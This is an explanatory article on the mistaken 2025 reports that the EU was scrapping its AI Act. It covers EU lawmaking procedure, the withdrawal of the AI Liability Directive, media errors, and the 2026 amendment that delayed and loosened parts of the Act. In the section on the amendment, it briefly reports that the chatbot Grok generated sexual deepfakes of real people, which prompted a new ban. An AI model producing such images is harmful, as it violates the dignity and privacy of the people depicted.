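# The false report that the EU is scrapping its AI Act

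## The AI Act and the ways an EU law can be changed or ended

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In 2025 headlines and commentators falsely reported that the EU was scrapping it. The EU has not repealed the Act, and there is no sign that the European Commission, which would have to propose a repeal, ever did so. The Commission did drop the AI Liability Directive in 2025, a separate draft law on compensation for harm from AI. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act delayed some of its duties and changed others.

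Three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposals. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amend those proposals and adopt or reject them. The laws they adopt are usually either directives, which each member state has to turn into national law, or regulations, such as the AI Act, which bind companies, public bodies and citizens across the Union directly.

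### What the Act requires

The Act sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI. According to the European Commission, most AI systems on the European market, including spam filters and video games, count as minimal risk. The Act adds no rules for them. It bans the most dangerous practices, of which there were eight when the law passed and nine after the 2026 amendment. The original eight include social scoring, scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and live facial recognition by police in public places. Member states may allow narrow exceptions to the last of these.

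The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can count as high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a robot. It can also count as high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on the Act, gives the example of software that screens job applicants' CVs. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and enter it in a public database. A bank that uses such software to screen CVs also has to follow the instructions, make a staff member responsible for oversight, and tell applicants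 that the system plays a part in the decision.

Transparency duties cover chatbots and generated content. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, providers must mark generated output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. Their providers must document the model, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs), the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must also evaluate such a model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

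Fines for breaking a ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

### The original timetable

These duties were never meant to start together. Article 113 of the Act separates entry into force, the day on which the law begins to exist as law, from application, the day from which a particular duty binds. As the lawmakers adopted it in 2024, it set these dates:

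| Date | What began, or was to begin |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty of "AI literacy": companies must see that staff who work with AI understand it well enough |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on who supervises what |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including transparency duties and the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
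| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) |

The AI Omnibus, the usual name for the 2026 amendment, has since moved the dates for high-risk systems.

### Withdrawing a draft

Withdrawal means that the Commission takes back a proposal that has not become law, which it can do alone. This leaves existing law unchanged, since a proposal binds no one.

The EU treaties do not explicitly give the Commission the power to withdraw a proposal, and Poptcheva (2015), writing for the Parliament's research service, called this power controversial. The closest provision is Article 293(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Commission to alter a proposal at any time "as long as the Council has not acted" but does not mention withdrawing one.

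The gap led to a lawsuit over financial aid. In 2011 the Commission proposed a framework for loans and grants to non-EU countries with balance-of-payments problems, under which the Commission would approve each package. Parliament and Council wanted to keep approving each one by legislation, and by April 2013 they had agreed in principle to write that into the text. On 8 May the Commission withdrew the proposal. The Council sued, supported by ten member states. It argued that the Commission may withdraw a draft only for objective reasons, such as events overtaking it or a long lack of notable progress, and that a wider power would amount to a veto over legislation. The Commission replied that because it alone decides whether to make a proposal, it alone decides whether to maintain one that the lawmakers have not yet adopted.

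The Commission won *Council v Commission* (2015), case C-409/13, at the Court of Justice, though on narrower terms than it had asked for. The judges held that the Commission's power to withdraw a proposal is inseparable from its power to make one and lasts until the Council acts, but is not a veto. The Commission must give Parliament and the Council its reasons and, if challenged, support them with "cogent evidence or arguments". When it objects to the lawmakers' amendments, it may withdraw the proposal if they would defeat its purpose, but only after taking due account of the concerns behind them. A withdrawal can also be challenged in court. Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected such a challenge over the AI Liability Directive in December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

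A long-stalled draft is probably the easiest kind for the Commission to withdraw, because even the Council's restrictive reading in 2013 allowed that. The Commission cannot withdraw a law once it is adopted, so its chance to withdraw the AI Act ended in the spring of 2024, when the Council approved the text.

### Repealing or amending a law in force

Repeal ends a law that is in force. Repealing a regulation like the AI Act requires a new legislative act, which the Commission must propose and both Parliament and the Council must adopt. Parliament or the Council may ask the Commission to propose a repeal, but the Commission can decline.

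Repealing the AI Act would require the ordinary legislative procedure, which Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* sets out. The Commission would propose a repealing regulation to Parliament and the Council, and Parliament would adopt a position at first reading. If the Council approved that position, the repeal would pass. If not, the Council would adopt its own position and send it to Parliament, which would have three months to respond. The Council's version would become law if Parliament accepted it or let the time run out. A majority of all Parliament's members could instead reject it, and the AI Act would then stand. The same majority could propose changes, and if the Council did not accept them all, a conciliation committee from the two institutions would look for a joint text that both would still have to approve. The Commission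 cannot complete a repeal by itself. A draft is the Commission's own until the Council acts on it, but an adopted regulation such as the AI Act is a joint act of Parliament and the Council, and only they can undo it by legislation.

Courts can also annul a law, though it may remain in effect for a time. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Annual Report 2015* (2016) describes a case about a 2005 decision on new drugs, which the Council had adopted under older treaty rules. Parliament argued that part of the decision was incompatible with the newer treaty rules. The Court held that the disputed provision kept its effects "until it is repealed, annulled or amended". In the same judgment, it annulled two later measures because the Council had failed to consult Parliament, but it left them in effect until replacements came into force, to avoid weakening control of the drugs involved.

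An amendment changes parts of a law, which stays in force under its old number, and normally follows the same procedure as a repeal. The AI Omnibus is an amendment. The European Parliament's official record, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, describes a regulation "amending" the Act, which 423 members voted for and 57 against, with 174 abstaining. The Council gave its final approval later the same month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Before the Parliament's vote, the Patriots for Europe group tried and failed to have the deal rejected, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Had the group succeeded, the AI Act would have stayed in force with its 2024 wording and original dates.

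The procedure sets no limit on how much an amendment may remove. Parliament and Council could in principle remove most of a regulation's duties and leave it formally in force, so readers cannot tell from the word "amended" how much of a law is left. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), described the Omnibus as "maintaining the law's main provisions", a judgement about content that needs checking against the text.

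The Commission has a limited power to amend the Act without new legislation, through what EU law calls delegated acts. It can revise, for example, the list of high-risk uses in Annex III or the 10^25 threshold for general-purpose models. Parliament or Council can block a delegated act by objecting. The treaties confine the power to "non-essential elements" of a law, as the Court of Justice of the European Union stressed in a 2015 ruling on visa rules, and the law itself must define the power's aims, content, scope and duration. The Commission could not use this power to repeal the Act or change the dates in Article 113.

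### Postponing duties, and not enforcing them

Lawmakers can postpone the date on which a duty starts to apply, which is known in Brussels as "stop the clock". Because the AI Act's dates are part of its text, changing them requires an amendment, which the Commission must propose and Parliament and the Council must agree to. The duty stays in the law, but nobody has to comply with it until the new date. It then applies without another vote, unless lawmakers change the law again.

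Some of the people most disappointed by the Omnibus had wanted a lighter law. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a critique of the amendment, legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time", criticisms that make sense only if the Act still exists.

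Non-enforcement requires no legal act. It happens when the responsible authorities do not investigate or punish breaches, whether because they lack staff, lack the will or fear a political quarrel. The law and its duties remain unchanged, and an authority can start enforcing them later. Under the AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. If a government never set up its authority, much of the Act would go unenforced on its territory, though the Commission could take that government to court.

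A planned delay in enforcement is different from changing or ending a law. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained its powers to enforce them, including by fines, only a year later, a gap lawmakers had planned in 2024. The Commission and national authorities started enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). There is dispute over how vigorously they are enforcing the rules. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the work. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

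### Why a partly applied law is easy to misdescribe

On 1 January 2026 the AI Act was in force and some of its bans had applied for nearly a year, but its duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, did not yet apply. A headline has room for only one of these facts. The high-risk rules contained the Act's heaviest duties, and more companies were waiting for them than for any other part, so readers could easily mistake news of their delay for news about the whole Act.

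Even specialists can use the legal terms loosely, which adds to the confusion. Agence Europe, an EU news service, wrote that the Omnibus "postpones the entry into force" of the high-risk obligations. Strictly speaking, those obligations had entered into force with the rest of the Act on 1 August 2024, and the Omnibus postponed their application. A reader who takes the phrase literally may conclude that this part of the law did not exist yet.

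The word "adopted" can also mislead, because most people take an adopted text to be a law. The European Commission writes on its page about the Act that the Omnibus proposal "was adopted on 19 November 2025", meaning that the commissioners had agreed to send it to Parliament and Council. The original dates remained law until the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

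## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and how its end was reported

The AI Liability Directive was a draft law that was meant to help people harmed by AI claim compensation, but it never became law. The Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act. When the Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the draft, some headlines gave the impression that the EU was dropping its AI rules in general.

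### What the draft would have done

Each EU country has its own rules on compensation for harm outside a contract. The injured person typically has to prove that the defendant was at fault, that there was damage, and that the fault caused the damage. AI makes this harder to prove, because the victim usually cannot see how a system produced its output and the company holds the documents that might explain it.

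The draft left the national rules in place and added two procedural aids, which Cristina Frattone analyses in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Under Article 3, a national court could order a company to disclose technical documentation about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. The claimant could request the order even before suing, but had to show that the claim was plausible. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.

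Article 4 would have created a rebuttable presumption of causation. If the claimant proved the other parts of the case, including fault, the court would presume the causal link, and the defendant would have to produce evidence against it. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

Frattone supports the aims of the draft but finds its wording vague. National courts could have interpreted "plausible" and "excessive difficulty" differently, and the draft did not define fault, so similar cases might still have had different outcomes across countries.

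### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks CVs, and the software marks women down because it learned from the records of a mostly male workforce. The employer rejects a qualified woman.

Under the AI Act, the software is a high-risk system. Once the high-risk duties apply, its developer must check the data for this kind of bias, and the employer must assign a person to oversee its use. An authority can fine either of them for failing to, but the applicant receives none of the money. She can complain to the authority and ask for an explanation of the decision, though the Act gives her no right to damages.

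To get damages she has to sue under national law, and the draft would have helped her do that. She could have asked a court to order disclosure of the software's documentation. If the documents showed that the developer had never checked its data, she could have used that breach of the AI Act to argue fault. The court could then have presumed that the breach led to her low ranking. She would still have had to prove her loss, and the developer could have responded with evidence that she would have ranked just as low without the bias.

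The draft might not have covered her case if a recruiter had looked at the ranking and made the final decision. Recital 15, part of its explanatory preamble, suggested that the draft did not cover damage "caused by a human assessment" when the AI system had only given advice. Frattone considers this a serious weakness, because people often follow such advice without much scrutiny, but argues in the Verfassungsblog article that courts could have worked around it.

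The Product Liability Directive, which the EU revised in 2024, would not help her much either. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault, and the revised version counts software as a product. It covers personal injury, damage to private property and loss of data, so someone injured by a faulty AI-controlled machine could rely on it. The rejected applicant has lost income and perhaps had her dignity insulted, but the directive excludes both pure financial loss and violations of personality rights. It also exempts manufacturers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale.

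Without the directive, someone harmed by AI would have to rely on national law, which may be enough. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, said that victims of AI discrimination still had recourse through national rules, and that differences between countries do not usually mean "massive differences in terms of outcome".

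### From proposal to withdrawal

Parliament had asked for EU liability rules in 2020, in a resolution by Axel Voss, a centre-right German member who later became its lead negotiator on the draft directive. Parliament's running history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, says lawmakers suspended discussions until they had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent them a version that matched the Act's final wording. That September a study for Parliament recommended going further, with a regulation covering software in general.

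Governments, however, showed a general lack of interest from the start, according to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird. The draft also met opposition in Parliament. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that the liberal member Svenja Hahn called it "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic" in a debate before the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

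Voss continued work on the directive. On 21 January 2025 he set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026, and a six-week consultation began on 3 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). Eight days later the Commission published its 2025 work programme, which listed the draft among its planned withdrawals. The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would consider a new proposal or a different approach.

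At that point the Commission had only said that it intended to withdraw the directive within six months. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, described the list as an invitation to debate. He said the Commission could keep a draft if lawmakers showed that they would do serious work on it, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*.

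Accounts of how Parliament's internal market committee responded seem to contradict each other, mainly because they describe different votes. The committee advised the legal affairs committee, which was in charge of the file. On 18 February the internal market committee's coordinators, who represent the political groups, voted to keep working on liability rules. The Euronews headline, *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025), somewhat overstated this vote. On 20 May the full committee adopted an opinion rejecting the draft, by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Sasdelli dates a hostile committee opinion to 24 February, but the European Parliament history, like Agence Europe, places it in May.

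The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025. The formal notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October and contains 32 of the 37 entries on the February list. One of the five missing entries is a proposed directive on equal treatment, pending since 2008, so being on the February list did not guarantee withdrawal in October. Reports in February that the EU had already "scrapped" the liability draft were several months early, although the draft was later withdrawn.

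On 3 December Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that the centre-right firmly opposed suing, and that progressive members gave up the idea to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

### What the work programme listed

Annex IV of the Commission's 2025 work programme lists the proposals it planned to withdraw, and Annex V lists the existing laws it planned to repeal. The Austrian parliament's copy, the European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), lists the AI liability proposal as number 32 in Annex IV and does not list the AI Act in either annex.

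Annex V has only four entries, all of them old:

- a 1989 regulation on rates for carrying goods by road between member states
- a 1990 regulation on classifying economic activities in statistics
- a 1996 decision on agricultural statistics
- a 2004 regulation on conserving genetic resources in agriculture

The Commission described them as obsolete or redundant. *2025 Commission work programme* (Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2025), a briefing for Parliament, makes the same distinction between the annexes, counting 37 intended withdrawals of pending proposals and four repeals of "existing legislation". It also notes that Annex II included a planned "fitness check", a kind of review, of the EU's digital rules. A review can lead to changes in a law, but it does not repeal anything.

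Another entry in Annex IV, number 29, is easy to mistake for an existing law on the same subject. It is a 2017 proposal for an ePrivacy Regulation, which would have set new rules on cookies and the confidentiality of messages. The proposal would have repealed the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which already dealt with many of the same matters. When the Commission withdrew the proposal, the 2002 directive stayed in force. A reader who saw only that the EU had dropped "ePrivacy" could easily have concluded that the directive was gone. Unlike the ePrivacy proposal, the AI liability draft was meant to apply alongside the existing law, the AI Act, and would not have replaced it.

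### The dispute over American pressure

The work programme came out on the evening of 11 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*. Earlier that day, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked Europe's technology rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris, saying that restricting AI now would mean "paralysing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Euractiv's *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reported that the Commission had added the draft directive to its final list after the summit.

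An earlier draft of the list gives this some support. Euractiv published the leaked draft on 5 February, according to The Good Lobby (2025), a non-profit that shared a copy. The draft, *Draft EC work programme annexes Feb 2025* (European Commission, 2025), still included the liability proposal among the files that the Commission wanted lawmakers to finish. The Commission therefore moved the proposal to the withdrawal list between the leaked draft and the final version.

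The same document weakens the case because, according to a note above its withdrawal list, the Commission would add more files. The Commission added eleven entries and removed two between the two versions. The additions included the equal treatment directive and a 2018 proposal on VAT, neither of which has an obvious connection with Vance's complaints. They also included a proposal on technology patents. The leak does not show when the Commission decided on these changes, some of which it may have settled before Vance spoke.

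Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that Washington had influenced the decision and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy, according to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*. Her denial is weak evidence by itself, because the Commission had good reason to deny American influence whether or not there was any. As Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Policy Pivot* points out, admitting that Europe had given in to American pressure would have damaged Europe's credibility.

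In April Virkkunen further argued to Parliament's legal affairs committee that the directive would not have produced uniform rules, because member states apply directives in different ways. She also said that the EU needed "to fully implement the AI Act before we propose new rules", according to *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* (Kroet, 2025). She was thus defending the withdrawal of the liability draft partly as a way to get on with the AI Act.

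The official reason given in February, "no foreseeable agreement", is open to question. Neither Parliament nor the Council had voted on the draft, and Poland, which then chaired the Council's work, had shown interest in continuing. Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave companies and victims with 27 different national systems. He suspected lobbying by large technology companies and told IAPP that the Commission had "caved" to them.

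Vance's speech may have affected the timing, or made an unpopular draft easier to give up, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the withdrawal. The draft was in trouble well before the summit, as governments were indifferent to it and some members of Parliament openly opposed it. Even if American pressure was decisive, it ended a proposal on damages rather than the AI Act. At the same summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to cut red tape but defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones.

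### Headlines and corrections

Some reports described the drafts as if they were laws already in force. *EU Scraps AI, Tech Patent Laws, Citing Regulatory Disagreements With US*, an eWeek article by Jackson (2025), has two errors in its title. The texts were proposals, and the Commission had not cited any disagreement with the United States. The Commission's phrase "no foreseeable agreement" referred to the EU's own lawmakers. The article's opening sentence corrects the first error by referring to "37 legislative proposals", but a later subheading says the EU has scrapped the "ePrivacy directive", which is the name of the law that stayed in force.

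China Daily came closest to claiming outright that the EU was giving up on regulating AI. On 13 February it published Shea (2025), *Europe set to abandon AI regulations*. The article opens by listing "regulation surrounding artificial intelligence" among 37 "legislative acts" that the Commission would withdraw. The second paragraph identifies the regulation as the AI liability directive, and the rest is mostly accurate. But Shea never mentions the AI Act, so a reader unaware of it could conclude that Europe would have no AI law left.

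The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a different mistake in 2025. The subtitle of its article *EU Loosens AI Regulations* refers to relaxing "some AI Act rules on developers' liability". The article summarises the Act and then reports that Virkkunen would withdraw "a provision that allowed citizens to sue AI companies for damages". The Act never contained such a provision, and "allowed" wrongly implies that people already had this right. The article does not claim that the EU was repealing the Act, and it ends by welcoming the law's flexibility. But its readers would have come away thinking that the EU had removed part of the Act in early 2025, when the text had not changed.

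A note by the British law firm Wiggin also contained an error, describing the liability draft as "adopted by the European Parliament in March 2024". Parliament approved the AI Act that month, but it never voted on the liability draft.

None of these publications reported that the EU had repealed the AI Act, and such outright claims are hard to find in the coverage from February 2025. The more common fault was an overly broad headline or phrase, often in an article that correctly named the withdrawn directive.

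Other journalists reported the withdrawal accurately without taking more space. *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit* (Coulter, 2025), published by the European start-up site Sifted, makes clear with the single word "proposed" that the rules were not yet law. The article then explains that the draft would have helped consumers claim compensation, and it mentions the AI Act separately.

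Corrections appeared within days. In Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025), published on 13 February, Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at Forrester, said that many people were "either celebrating or mourning" and that both reactions were "out of place". The liability draft was one part of a larger framework with the AI Act at its core, and companies still had to meet the Act's requirements, some of which were already enforceable. The Act's bans had applied since 2 February, and the Commission had published guidelines on them on 4 February.

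The technology site The Stack put the correction in a subheading, "End of the AI Liability Directive; not AI regulation". Its article, *European policymakers have buried a controversial “AI liability directive”*, quotes Peter van der Putten of the software company Pegasystems, who said that the AI Act would still protect people, and ends with the Act's timetable and its eight bans. However, an explanatory note inside one of his quotations calls the draft directive the "AI Liability Act", mixing the names of the two laws.

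The Batch corrected its account in 2026, when its article *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* described the liability draft as "separate from the AI Act". However, the article dated the withdrawal to February 2026, a year after the announcement.

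## The plans to pause or delay the Act and the amendment of 2026

By the summer of 2025, the argument had moved from the liability draft to the AI Act. Between June and November, the Commission left open the possibility of a delay, denied that there would be one, and then proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties. Parliament and the Council changed the proposal and adopted it in 2026 as the AI Omnibus.

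### Calls for a pause and the Commission's replies

When the EU's telecommunications ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025, Poland promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. The EU had already used this mechanism for its rules on corporate sustainability reporting, the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) pointed out. heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that the Czech government wanted two more years for some duties that did not yet apply, and that Germany was open to later deadlines because technical standards were late.

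Virkkunen was open to a delay if standards and guidelines came too late. "We should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act," she said, according to CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays* (2025). She also warned the ministers that even discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules.

On 3 July the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, published a letter asking von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop". As Kroet reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025), they wanted to pause the duties for general-purpose models, which were a month away, and the high-risk duties due in August 2026. They did not ask to pause the bans, which already applied, or to repeal the Act.

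The Commission answered the next day. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," and said there was no pause either, according to *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025). He said the deadlines were set in law and named three. The first had passed in February, and the second, for general-purpose models, took effect as planned in August 2025. The third, for high-risk systems, was set for August 2026 but was later moved.

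Other statements from the same period were less firm. Isabelle Roccia wrote in a column for the IAPP (2025) that Virkkunen had said a decision on a pause would come by late August. Another Commission spokesperson said of the planned digital simplification package that "all options remain open for consideration at this stage", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025).

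In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness underlies much of the EU's simplification drive, also called for a pause. On 22 September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a parliamentary committee, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act." The word "overall" left room for a partial delay, but few people would have noticed it in the Euronews story, which was headed *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025).

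By 7 November the Commission had stopped denying that it might delay parts of the Act. The Financial Times had seen a draft that would give companies already using high-risk systems a one-year grace period and put off fines for transparency breaches until August 2027. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Regnier as saying that "a reflection is still ongoing" about delaying "targeted parts" of the Act. The Commission also told Nolan that it would "always remain fully behind the AI Act and its objectives". It proposed the delay on 19 November.

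Volman's statement was compatible with that proposal, which was much narrower than an overall moratorium. Regnier's July statement is harder to defend. He was describing the law as it stood, but he had ruled out a pause and a grace period without qualification, and the November proposal contained both. Anyone who remembered that statement had a reason to discount the Commission's later assurances and to suspect that a delay was the first step towards dropping the law, but this was weak evidence of a plan to repeal it. None of the ideas reported in those months, from Poland's mechanism to the leaked draft, would have ended the Act.

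### Late standards and the move to fixed dates

The Commission's main stated reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The Act requires, for example, that the data used to develop a high-risk system meet quality criteria, but it leaves much of the technical detail to standards written by European standards bodies. A developer that follows an approved standard can presume that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the developer has to decide for itself how much testing is enough, and the authorities may disagree.

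The standards were late. *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter from DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, said that most of the standards would not be ready when the high-risk duties began. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds that member states were slow to set up their authorities. In July 2026 the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

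Late standards, however, do little to explain why the amendment softens the duty to train staff. Political pressure may also have played a part in the changes. An unnamed senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the Act.

The proposal of 19 November tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision that adequate support for compliance was available. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have begun six months after that decision for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. Without a decision, they would still have begun on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. The longest possible delays were therefore 16 and 12 months, respectively.

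Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that standards alone would not have been enough, because the Commission also had to confirm that the support was adequate. The Commission would therefore have controlled when the Act's heaviest duties began, and companies would have been preparing without knowing the date.

Parliament and the Council removed this mechanism and made the two latest dates the only dates. According to the preamble, the Commission should have guidance and other support ready in good time, so that no further delay is needed. The duties will start on those dates whether the standards are finished early or are late again, unless lawmakers amend the Act a second time.

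### From proposal to law

When the European Commission published the proposal, it stated in *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) that the proposal would go to Parliament and the Council "for adoption". The two had little time, because the original high-risk duties would take effect on 2 August 2026 if they failed to agree. The Council settled its position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March, according to the Spanish law firm LetsLaw's *The EU AI Act Has Not Been Postponed* (2026). Michael McNamara, an Irish member and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said in 2025 that a delay was acceptable but that a long one could make the law lose momentum.

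The talks nearly failed over AI in regulated products such as machinery, toys and medical devices, not over the delay itself (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). Parliament wanted to remove all these sectors from the Act and leave the Commission to add AI requirements to each sector's safety law later. Most governments were unsympathetic, but the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for the idea. A session in late April ended in deadlock. The compliance website Agent Liability EU had listed it for 28 April in *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* (2026).

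Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that removed only one of twelve sectors, machinery, from the Act's direct rules. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. Lawmakers had it enter into force on the third day after publication, 27 July, to meet the August deadline. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists both the amendment and the original Act as "In force".

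### What the amendment changed

The table shows the main changes, with dates from the text of the amending regulation.

| Effect | Part of the Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Delayed | High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Delayed | Machine-readable marking of generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | From 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2026 |
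| Delayed | National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | From 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 |
| Loosened | AI literacy | Companies must support staff in learning about AI, but need not ensure a sufficient level |
| Loosened | AI in machinery | Moves to the machinery law, which must have matching requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Loosened | AI in other regulated products | Narrower definition of a safety component; Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent rules elsewhere can replace duties in the Act |
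| Loosened | Companies just above the "small and medium" size | Simpler paperwork and lower ceilings for some fines |
| Left alone | The eight original bans | Apply since 2 February 2025 |
| Left alone | Duties for general-purpose AI models | Apply since 2 August 2025 |
| Left alone | Telling people that they are talking to a machine; disclosing deepfakes | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| Added | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
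| Added | Powers of the AI Office | Sole supervisor of most systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms |

Some published summaries contain errors. EUbusiness and LetsLaw give the extra time for marking generated content as three months, but it runs from 2 August to 2 December, which is four months, as the preamble states. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the Commission's deadline for dealing with overlapping product rules, a year later than the date in the regulation.

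The amendment loosens the AI literacy requirement but does not remove it. The old wording required companies to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among staff, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Companies must now take measures "to support the development" of literacy, and the new text specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level.

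Parliament and the member states added the new ban to the Commission's proposal after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexual deepfakes. Caroli puts the number of cases in the millions. The ban is often called the "nudifier" ban, after apps that undress people in photographs. It takes up two new points in Article 5, one for intimate images and one for child sexual abuse material, so Orrick counts it as two bans.

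A provider breaks the ban by selling a system made for this purpose. A provider also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent that. A general image generator with working safeguards therefore remains legal. A person or company using AI professionally breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material.

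### The duties on a maker of CV-screening software

Consider a company that launched a tool for ranking job applicants in 2024 and still sells it to private employers.

In February 2025 the bans and the literacy duty began to apply to the company. The literacy duty required it to make sure its staff understood AI well enough. Most of the bans were irrelevant to a tool that only read CVs, but the company would have risked breaking the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace if it had added a feature that inferred applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews.

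The same two duties applied to the company in November 2025. The Act's chapter on penalties had applied since 2 August, so breaking a ban could now lead to a fine. The duties for general-purpose models had also begun, but they fell on the supplier of any such model inside the tool. The Commission's proposal of 19 November did not change the law, which still required the company to meet the high-risk duties by 2 August 2026. If the company stopped preparing, it was relying on Parliament and the Council to agree to the proposal in time.

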